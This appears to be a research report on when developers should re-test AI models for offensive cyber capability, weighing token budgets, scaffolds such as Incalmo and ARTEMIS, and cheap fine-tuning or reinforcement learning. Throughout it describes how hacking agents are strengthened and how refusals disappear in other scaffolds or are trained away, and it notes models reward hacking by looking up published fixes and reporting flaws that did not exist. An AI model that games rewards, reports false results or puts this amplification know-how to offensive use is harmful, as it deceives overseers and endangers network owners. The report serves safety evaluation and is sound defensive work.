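In their study of larger budgets, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private, narrower tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their earlier work so that long attempts would fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once. Older and newer models both did better with more budget, but the newer ones gained more. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

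AISI illustrates the consequence with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the developer's threshold for concern is a 20% success rate, the model reaches it at about 14 million tokens. The same model, with unchanged weights, would therefore fall below the threshold in a test capped at 2 million tokens and above it in one capped at 50 million.

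Raising the token limit has just as large an effect on measured time horizons. In a follow-up, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and one recent model's horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would take about a year to produce that sixfold increase. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

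A small token budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and a re-testing schedule based on the smaller budget would leave too much time between tests.

This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared how long each takes a person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like a real intrusion.

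Testing at 50 million tokens is affordable. AISI's most expensive attempts cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. To choose a budget, Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls as a larger budget produces more successes, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Its minimum is a good guide to the average cost of an attack, but the budget that achieves it is a poor limit for a safety test, because an attacker who wants one valuable target may be willing to spend more.

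AISI notes that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Its follow-up found similar gains in software engineering and mathematics but none in a healthcare test, where the model has few ways to check its own work.

### When more tokens don't help

Older or weaker models may gain nothing from a larger token budget. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that solved only about 8% and 10% of Cybench tasks in the joint exercise by AI safety institutes. Both stopped improving before 1 million tokens. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed the score of one of them, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. It had been repeating plans that had already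 failed.

The curve can also flatten because the test is too easy. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran several models three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt, then checked which solutions had cost less than $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with public weights, solved 76% of the tasks within the lower limit and 86% within the higher one. GPT-5.5 solved 94%, mostly for less than $0.80. Its score on this benchmark had little room to rise, even if more spending would let it solve harder tasks.

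A developer therefore has to measure the whole curve of score against token budget to know how much an extra token improves a given model's score. According to *CT0* (2026), a Cybench score reported without a budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

### What a different scaffold is worth

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain from a scaffold. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and a toolkit, also called Incalmo, that turns a model's decisions about an attack into working commands. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a critical asset, such as a sensitive database, in 3 of the 40 networks with the best earlier set-up and in 37 with the toolkit. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each.

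With the toolkit, much smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded in most of the networks, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the toolkit mattered more than model size. This is a problem for any policy that exempts small models from testing because of their low training compute.

The size of the gain is partly due to the set-up. The same team designed the toolkit and the networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges that some of the tools were made with these scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. The attacks also relied on known flaws, and nobody was defending the networks.

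In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) avoided artificial targets by using a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. They gave points for each flaw according to its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in a scaffold called CyAgent, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 53.2 in the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS. It scored lower than all ten human professionals in the study when run in CyAgent, but higher than five of them when run in ARTEMIS.

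On Cybench, however, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep working across many machines, which a single-machine task hardly requires, but adds no security knowledge. A developer that checked the new scaffold on Cybench alone would have concluded that it made no difference. The live comparison is only suggestive, since each set-up ran once and ARTEMIS worked for ten hours while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. But an attacker would benefit from that persistence too.

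The choice of scaffold can make a large difference on Cybench when the weaker scaffold is restrictive. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model from Alias Robotics, where most of them work, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. It solved 7 tasks in the worst scaffold and 15 in each of the two best. The worst had few tools and a limit of $10 and 100 turns per task, so some of the difference is due to budget. When agents in four different scaffolds worked on the same task and shared their findings, they solved 19 tasks. This cost $5,480 in total, slightly more than one of the two best scaffolds had cost alone.

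In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far someone could improve a hacking agent with eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, which costs less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, and 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model originally solved 58% of the tasks in one attempt, and the best method that left its weights unchanged raised the success rate to above 81%. One of the five methods they tested retrains the model, so it belongs with the experiments on fine-tuning.

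A task counts towards the 81% if any of several attempts succeeds. An attacker cracking a stolen file on their own computer can try repeatedly and see when an attempt works. But they may get only one chance at a login page that locks the account after a few failures, and Wei and colleagues found that a small budget helped much less with only one attempt.

| Source | Fixed model | Test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
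|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 simulated networks | 3 networks | 37 networks |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Live university network | 19.4 points | 53.2 points |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Cybench | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini | 33 Cybench tasks | 7 tasks | 15 tasks, or 19 with shared findings |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 36 competition tasks | 58% | over 81% |
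| Kassianik and colleagues | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 39 Cybench tasks | 76% at $0.80 | 86% at $2.10 |

These figures can't be averaged into a typical gain, because each depends on how poor the weaker set-up was. None of the experiments included the comparison models needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. They do support a warning that a developer who tests with a basic scaffold leaves the most room for a customer to find a better set-up.

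### Which changes should trigger a test

A developer could turn these results into rules about deployment. The multiples below are illustrative, since nobody has tested such rules.

| Change | Possible rule | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Re-test if the tool removes an obstacle that stopped the model in the last full cyber evaluation | The developer for its own products, otherwise the customer |
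| Internet access | Re-test when a model that evaluators tested offline goes online | Whoever controls the network |
| Longer permitted runs | Re-test when the limit exceeds the largest budget tested | The developer, if it hosts the model |
| Several agents working together | Re-test when a product first lets agents share findings | The developer for its own products, otherwise the customer |
| Cheaper tokens | Re-test when the same money buys four times the tested budget | Anyone who reads the price list |

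Whether a new tool triggers a re-test has to depend on what the tool makes possible. Seah and colleagues removed either the command-line tool or the tool for running Python from their two agents' scaffolds, but left the software itself on the machine. The agents usually found another way to do the same thing, and success rates fell only slightly, although token use rose as much as 120-fold on one benchmark when the Python tool was missing. Adding a tool that duplicates an existing one should likewise change little, so a rule that counted every new tool would cause many needless tests. By contrast, a toolkit like Incalmo changes which attacks a model can complete. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* adds further support, citing experiments by separate research groups in which interactive tools, task delegation and external memory each improved results on their own.

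There is less evidence on internet access because none of the controlled comparisons varied it. The case for treating it as a trigger is that a connected model can look up published flaws and reach outside systems. AISI used to routinely leave internet access on during its cyber tests. A developer that does the same has already covered this change, but it risks incidents like those that led AISI to tighten its security.

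Longer runs are the easiest change to write a rule for, because the developer can compare the token budget it tested with the one it plans to offer. If it tested at 50 million tokens and plans to let customers run agents for 200 million, the test no longer covers the product. But the developer could reasonably skip the new test for a weak model whose score stopped rising at 1 million tokens.

The evidence on using several agents together is promising but limited. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the four scaffolds solved 17 tasks without sharing findings and only two more when they shared them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent group of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries. That result is more serious than two extra competition tasks, and it suggests that evaluators should test groups of agents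 on long attacks, where dividing the work is more useful.

Lower token prices are a weak trigger for re-testing. If the price of DeepSeek v4 Flash fell by 62%, someone with $0.80 to spend on each task could get the results that now cost $2.10. A more efficient scaffold has the same effect. One of the two best scaffolds in the comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues solved its 15 tasks for a third of the other's cost. But a 100-million-token attack on AISI's company network already costs about $85 with an Opus model. At that rate a billion tokens would cost $850, which would not stop a serious attacker. Lower prices matter more for attacks on thousands of targets at once, so they are a better reason to revisit an estimate of total harm than to repeat a test of what the model can do.

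Relaxing a model's safeguards requires no new capability test if the developer ran full cyber evaluations with safeguards off from the start. It requires only a new decision about who gets access. Scores measured with safeguards on can understate what a model is able to do. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of Cybench attempts because it refused the other 90.6%. Every attempt it didn't refuse succeeded. If a developer had relied on this score and later relaxed the safeguards for trusted customers, the model's usable hacking ability would have jumped without any retraining.

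### When outsiders build the scaffold

These rules work best for products that the developer runs itself. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can still see how many tokens they use and often which tools they have described to the model. It could re-test when, for example, the longest 1% of customers' runs exceed the largest tested budget. But a customer can hide a large operation by dividing it among several accounts or companies. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that built on progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. A developer that watches only its own model would see a short and fairly ordinary session.

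Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't see what scaffolds, tools or inference budgets other people use with it. Wei and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-32B-Coder without needing anyone's permission, and its developer, Alibaba, had no way to notice.

Third-party scaffolds can also affect whether a model refuses. In the study by Lin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Anthropic's coding tool and GPT-5 refused it in the MAPTA scaffold, but neither refused in ARTEMIS. A developer that measures refusals only in its own product may therefore overestimate how often its model will refuse in other scaffolds.

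Some researchers tell developers what they have found, but attackers with a better private scaffold will not. Singer and colleagues informed leading AI companies of their results and published their code, so a developer could add the toolkit to its own tests. At up to $15 per attack, one attempt on each of the 40 networks would cost up to $600 in tokens, if failed attempts cost no more than successful ones.

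Anthropic reports that a set-up mistake connected Claude to the open internet during cyber tests, although the instructions described a simulation without internet access. If professional evaluators can miss this, a developer that relies on customers to report changes will miss far more. Testing on a fixed schedule is more realistic for outside scaffolds. For example, every three months the developer could run the unchanged model on a fixed sample of long tasks, using the best scaffolds made public since the last test.

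### Testing at full strength, with a margin

A developer can avoid many of these repeat tests by setting up the original test so that later deployments are unlikely to produce a higher score. It would use the strongest scaffold available, turn off the safeguards, provide every tool customers are likely to have and set a very large inference budget. It would then add a safety margin, like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy but measured in test scores. As long as the model's score plus the margin is below the level of concern, small changes in deployment need no new test.

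Suppose that the hypothetical model with a 30% success rate at 50 million tokens would become a concern at 50%, a margin of 20 percentage points. If each doubling of the budget keeps adding 5.4 points, larger budgets alone would use up the margin at about 660 million tokens, so the developer could approve runs of 100 million or 200 million without another test. Now suppose that someone publishes a scaffold that adds 12 points, equivalent to the move from 15 to 19 out of 33 tasks. Larger budgets would then use up the remaining 8 points at about 140 million tokens, so the margin would no longer cover a run of 200 million.

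This approach is also difficult in practice because there may be no single strongest scaffold. In the comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the best scaffolds each solved 15 tasks, but four scaffolds together solved 17, because some tasks were solved only by a scaffold with a lower overall score. Strong testing also requires expert judgement. When AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a real cloud system, one model found a serious attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000, but AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the important reports from the rest.

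A developer needs a simple, fixed set-up to measure the capability delta from the reference model, and a full-strength set-up to estimate the model's maximum capability. AISI uses a simple set-up, with a basic scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to keep its time horizons comparable over the years, and it accepts that this understates what models can do.

The margin runs out fastest when an outside scaffold removes an obstacle that had stopped the model completely. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of 40 networks without the Incalmo toolkit and 37 with it. A developer who had seen only the first result could have considered a tripling to 9 a generous allowance. Small gains in the past are weak evidence that the next gain will be small, since the model may already have most of the skills the attack requires and lack only one.

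A margin set for one model also can't be reused for the next. In one of the simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't get past searching for targets with standard tools and needed the Incalmo toolkit to go further. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past that stage and identified the vulnerable software with standard tools alone. The newer model no longer needed the scaffold for this step, but a new scaffold could still improve its performance. Newer models also gain more from large inference budgets, so a margin of the same size covers fewer future changes.

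Finally, the developer has to know the highest score the model can reach. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on the same principle. But Mythos Preview was still improving on the company network at 100 million tokens, so AISI had measured only a lower bound. On AISI's narrow tasks, the model solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, which left no harder task on which to measure a margin. In either case the developer cannot calculate how much margin is left, so it has to re-test after each significant change in deployment, build harder tests, or apply the safeguards as though the model had already reached the threshold.

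## Experiments that change the model cheaply: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The margin that protects an approved model against new scaffolds must also cover changes to its weights, some of which cost very little. In 2026 one research team spent an estimated $121 to turn a small public model into a capable specialist at taking over Linux machines. A year earlier, OpenAI tried to make its own public model better at hacking, allowing for a seven-figure budget, and gained almost nothing.

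### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning and has good training infrastructure but cannot build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They also used reinforcement learning to improve its hacking on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, giving it a command line and a web browser.

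The researchers then tested the model on professional-level tasks kept out of training, and on five simulated networks. Its score on the professional tasks rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of OpenAI's o3. Without hints, neither model completed any of the networks. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

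The cyber comparison included no other company's models. On biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 and found it was generally the strongest, but they did not give the other models the same extra training. The study therefore can't show whether a hacker would have done better to start from a different open model.

Several things limited the gain. The released model had never refused in the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as waiting on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agent skills.

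This is good evidence that one training run added little to one model, but much weaker evidence about stronger base models, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose a model makes 16 independent attempts at each training task. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only 1.6% of tasks produce any success to learn from. That share rises to 15% at a 1% success rate and 81% at 10%. A stronger model could therefore learn from network attacks in which gpt-oss never succeeded, although it would have less left to learn from easy tasks.

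Two models with similar scores can respond differently to the same training. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several public models on identical data and tested them on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Two of the models had 32 billion parameters each. The one from the Qwen2.5 family started with an average score of 23.2% and gained 4.6 percentage points, while the one from the newer Qwen3 family started at 22.0% and gained 11.4.

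### Larger gains on smaller budgets

The Cyber-Zero data came from a form of distillation. One model played the hacker while another imitated a computer's replies, guided by published solutions to old competition tasks. The researchers kept 9,464 successful simulated attempts and trained the student models to reproduce them.

Many of the same researchers nearly matched that result with a twentieth of the data. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), teacher models attempted real, running tasks, and training on 486 of their successful attempts raised Qwen3-32B's average score by 9.9 points. Its success rate on Cybench rose from 5% to 17.5%. The amount of training was therefore a poor predictor of the gain.

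A much larger student model can also improve. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, on successful attempts by another public model, GLM 5.2. They tested it on CyberGym, where a model receives a description of a known flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Qwen's success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, exceeding GLM 5.2's 43.3%.

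The student could overtake its teacher because Yang and colleagues gave the teacher a written procedure for analysing flaws and kept only the attempts that worked. The student learned to follow the procedure without seeing it. Testing the teacher therefore does not establish an upper limit on what its students can do. But much of the training material came from public collections of flaws in open-source software, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with similar projects.

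Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, controlled more carefully for familiarity with the test. They trained Qwen3 4B, a model small enough for a home computer, to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. They generated practice machines automatically and excluded the passwords, file locations and programs that appeared in the final test. Distillation raised the model's success rate from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. Without this training, a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 51.7%.

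The skill was narrow, however. Normann and colleagues had left one family of weaknesses out of training, and the finished model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on that family. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the special training, succeeded in all 10. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every task in the test. Cheap training had brought a weak model close to the frontier on one kind of task. That is a serious concern for a developer of small public models, but less so for a company whose models already lead.

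Reinforcement learning can also improve larger models, but it costs more. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a $2.6 million run on coding, office, visual and hacking tasks. During the run, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and its score on Xiaomi's own hacking test also rose.

| Source | Model | Extra training | Test | Before | After |
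|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | Distillation, 9,464 simulated attempts | Three sets of capture-the-flag tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | Distillation, 486 real attempts | The same three sets | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 | Distillation | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Taking over Linux machines | 40.8% | 93.3% |
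| *MiMo-V2.6* | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Reinforcement learning | DeepSWE (coding) | 58.4% | 72.6% |

Other results are less clear. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from solving 10% of cryptography tasks to 30%, but these scores come from the training itself. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 33 of its own successful attempts and report better results on unseen tasks. But by their own count, the model failed an average of 16.2 of the 36 test tasks before this training and 16.8 after it.

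### Would a compute rule have fired?

Xiaomi's figures allow a rough calculation. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining took about

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning would buy 1.3 million chip-hours, or about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Total training compute would rise by a factor of 1.25, or 1.5 if chips cost only $1 an hour.

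A twofold, fourfold or sixfold rule would not have triggered a test in either case. At $2 an hour, Xiaomi would need four runs of this size to double the total and twelve to quadruple it. The true factor is probably lower still, because chips often run well below capacity when they generate text for a model to learn from.

Distillation adds almost nothing to training compute. In CTF-Dojo, the student model, Qwen3-32B, was trained twice on 486 attempts of at most 32,768 tokens each, or at most 32 million tokens in total. Even if its pretraining had used only one trillion tokens, very few for a recent model, this would have raised its training compute by about 0.003%. Generating the attempts with the teacher models also took compute, but even if that made the increase a hundred times larger, it would still be below 1%.

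An effective-compute rule like the one Anthropic had in 2025, which converted test results into units of compute, could have detected some of these gains, but only if its tests had included hands-on hacking or long coding tasks.

### Did knowledge scores rise as well?

Direct evidence is scarce because researchers who train models to hack rarely report knowledge scores from before and after training. Yang and colleagues included security questions in their training data but left rigorous evaluation of the model's answers to future work.

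*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the model's scores on written tests before and after reinforcement learning. The model gained 5.8 points at matching flaws to their root causes and 9.7 at identifying attack techniques, while its scores on most other benchmarks stayed about the same. Such training might therefore change scores more on knowledge tests that require analysis than on those that test recall. But the comparison includes no hands-on hacking.

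Before training, Qwen 3.5 almost never used the exploration and validation steps in Yang and colleagues' procedure, but afterwards it used each about once per attempt. Normann and colleagues suggest that their model failed on the untrained family of weaknesses because it lacked background knowledge that reinforcement learning had not supplied. Both observations fit the idea that this training mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows. If so, a knowledge score could stay flat while hacking skill doubles, much as happened between Alias Robotics' two models.

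### Three designs for a post-training trigger

A developer could re-test after any further training, after a set amount of post-training compute, or after a change in the training method or the kind of task. The table shows how differently these rules would apply to five real training runs. It assumes a compute limit of 10,000 chip-hours and a list of sensitive fields that includes computer security.

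| Training run | Chip-hours | Any further training | Over 10,000 chip-hours | New method or sensitive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux specialist | About 60, at $2 an hour | Test | No test | Test |
| Security texts | Over 4,000 | Test | No test | Test |
| Indian languages | About 53,000 | Test | Test | No test, if the methods are familiar |
| Computer use | About 61,000 | Test | Test | Test only if the list includes computer use |
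| Xiaomi's run | About 1.3 million, at $2 an hour | Test | Test | No test, if the previous model had similar training |

The Linux specialist is Normann and colleagues' model. *RedSage* (2026) describes the training on security texts, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the language training, and *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning on computer use.

Testing after any further training would catch all of these runs, but it would also require a full evaluation after every correction to a model's tone or language. Developers would also have to decide when a change counts as finished, because a training run produces many intermediate versions. In Normann and colleagues' experiments, success on practice machines that the model had not seen peaked after 200 to 400 steps and then fell, by 15 percentage points in one case, so testing only the last version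 would have understated what the best version could do. A developer that plans to release or use an earlier version has to test that version.

In the clearest cases, the compute limit triggers a test of the language model, which is probably a false alarm, and misses the specialist that learned to take over machines. Lowering the limit to 50 chip-hours would catch the specialist but also nearly every other training run. It would still miss Wei and colleagues' self-training run, which took 7.1 chip-hours, although that run may not have improved the model. A limit is still useful as a backstop for very large runs if the developer adds up the compute from all post-training since the last full evaluation.

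A rule based on method and field handles these cases best, but its main weakness is that it misses increases in the amount of training. A developer that has trained one model on hacking tasks can use ten times as many for the next without changing the method or the field. To catch this, the developer could also re-test when reinforcement-learning compute in sensitive fields has doubled since the reference model. Doubling is only a starting point, since nobody has measured how much hacking skill it usually adds.

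The list of fields is also hard to draw up. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for harmless purposes can produce dangerous skills. Leaving coding off the list could mean missing a coding model that has become much better at finding security flaws, but including it may make the rule apply to almost every update, because leading developers train most of their models to code. The least bad solution is probably to reserve automatic full evaluations for security training and new training methods, and to run a small set of hacking tasks after coding or computer-use training.

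That set has to stay out of training. For all four kinds of reward that Normann and colleagues tried, success on the training machines stayed high while success on unseen machines fell. Xiaomi found that its models sometimes earned rewards on coding tasks by looking up the published fix. In either case, a trigger based on a higher training score could set off a re-test even though the model had not become more skilled.

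These experiments are also a reason not to apply OpenAI's default of no added safeguards to a derived model that was trained on taking over machines. The developer should have to show that the model's capability has not increased significantly, instead of waiting for a reason to believe that it has.

### When others do the training

None of these designs works once a model's weights are public. Alibaba developed Qwen 3.5, but Yang and colleagues, who are outside the company, nearly doubled its CyberGym score and published the result. Even if Alibaba had promised to re-test after any further training, its training records would not have shown the outsiders' work, and the outsiders had made no such promise themselves.

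Laws could extend the duty to modified models. Wei and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered versions of a model that others had fine-tuned within a set compute limit. The bill would have settled which models the rules applied to, but a regulator would still have had to find out that someone had fine-tuned one, and a $121 training run leaves little trace.

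Before release, however, the developer can do the training that it expects others to do. OpenAI's study is a useful example, but one attempt with 264 tasks does not give a reliable upper limit on what such training can achieve. A developer should also try distillation from the strongest available teacher and repeat the exercise with several kinds of training data. Large differences between the results would be a reason for a wider safety margin. If the most capable version comes close to a dangerous level, the developer can still withhold the weights.

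After release, new tests can still warn software makers and other defenders that a widely available model has become more dangerous. It makes sense to repeat the worst-case training when a stronger teacher model or a better training method becomes public, or by a fixed date if neither does. For example, Yang and colleagues' method would justify retesting older models of similar size.

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it added little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach a dangerous level of capability without any single large step. Developers of open models can prevent this if, besides comparing each release with other open models, they set a fixed limit on hacking skill and apply it to the strongest fine-tuned version they can produce.

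Closed models can also contribute to this problem, because their answers can serve as training data. Zhuo and colleagues did not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as teachers because the companies restrict such use, but an attacker might ignore the restriction. A company with a closed model could watch for customers who collect large numbers of the model's successful hacking attempts, but it could not test a student model that someone else trained on them.

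## The record of 2025 and 2026: which triggers would have caught the jumps

Unlike a controlled experiment, a real release changes several things about a model at once, and the developer discloses only some of them. We can still review the largest jumps in hacking skill since mid-2025 and ask which triggers would have prompted a test, and whether the test would have come in time.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: new training and a longer attention span

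In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Two other models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1, came out in between.

Much of the gain came from a technique called compaction. When a model has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, it condenses its earlier work and carries on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes Codex-Max as the company's first model trained to do this, and OpenAI's evaluators let it use up to ten context windows per task. Compaction helps with hacking tasks because each failed command can produce pages of output. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI called the ability to work for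 extended periods the "forcing function" behind the company's warning about future models. He added that a defended network would catch such brute-force attacks fairly easily.

Codex-Max also improved on GPT-5 in tests on simulated networks. It passed all four scenarios that both models attempted, up from none for GPT-5. OpenAI had these results by the launch on 18 November. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that the model fell short of the High threshold, and the company pointed to the model's inconsistency in exploiting web application flaws.

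Irregular tested the same weights and saw no jump. Codex-Max solved 26 of its 41 challenges, while GPT-5 solved 29. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, but its challenges also differed from OpenAI's, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, a developer that relied on a quick comparison in its old test set-up could have concluded that the new model was slightly weaker.

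A trigger for new training methods would have fired, because no earlier OpenAI model had learned compaction. A rule on inference budgets would also have fired, because a model that can work through ten context windows can benefit from a much larger budget on each task. It is less clear whether a general capability trigger would have fired. OpenAI describes the gains on its tests of AI research skill as modest, although they included the highest scores of any OpenAI model to date in software engineering and in replicating research papers. A developer waiting for a large general gain might have skipped the cyber tests, even though the model's capture-the-flag score had nearly tripled.

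OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether total training compute had risen fourfold. A rule based on pretraining loss would almost certainly not have triggered a re-test, because OpenAI released Codex-Max during the years when its pretraining loss barely improved.

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. For new models, this assumption replaces the trigger. It prevents misses caused by a trigger failing to fire, but it accepts false alarms. That is a reasonable trade when scores can triple between August and November. The first model that OpenAI treated as High followed in February 2026.

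### Irregular's hard tasks: a jump with no single owner

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* covers the same months across several developers. Leading models scored near zero on the hardest of its private tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. These tasks require a model to chain several flaws, work out an undocumented network protocol or break an unfamiliar form of encryption. Scores on the easy and medium tasks had risen steadily for 18 months.

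Each point in the series averages the best public models of the time, and Irregular changed its scaffolds between points. Irregular credits the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolding, but gives no separate figures for each, so we can't use the series to confirm or refute any one trigger. The 60% figure also seems inconsistent with Irregular's test of Codex-Max, which solved none of six hard challenges in the same season. Differences in tasks, models and scaffolds could all contribute to that gap.

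The series is more useful for choosing test questions. A developer that had tracked only hard tasks would have recorded almost all zeros for a year and then a sudden jump. It would have had earlier warning from the medium tasks. A small set of hacking tasks for routine checks should therefore include some that the current model solves about half the time, because scores on those have the most room to rise or fall.

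Irregular also discusses GTG-1002, an intrusion campaign in which attackers built their own software around a frontier model. The model helped with reconnaissance, exploitation and movement through networks, while people chose the targets and checked the work. It sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. No one had to retrain a model for this, so triggers based on training or benchmark scores would have missed it. A rule requiring a re-test for new scaffolds would have helped only if the model's developer had seen what the attackers were building.

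### Mythos Preview and the checkpoint that followed

AISI received Claude Mythos Preview for testing before the model's limited release in April 2026. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's previous best model in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, completed on average six fewer steps than Mythos Preview.

The two models were only about two months apart, so a rule requiring a new test three or six months after Opus 4.6 would not yet have applied. A rule based on changes in tools or budgets would not have required a test either, because AISI gave both models the same network and the same limit. The compute ratio between them is not public.

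A general capability trigger based on software benchmarks would probably have fired. AISI calculated a doubling time for METR's measurements of software skill, a broader field than hacking, of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The model was therefore at or above the software trend, though one extra point has a limited effect on a fitted trend. The trigger would have prompted a cyber test but would not have predicted how far the model would exceed AISI's cyber trend.

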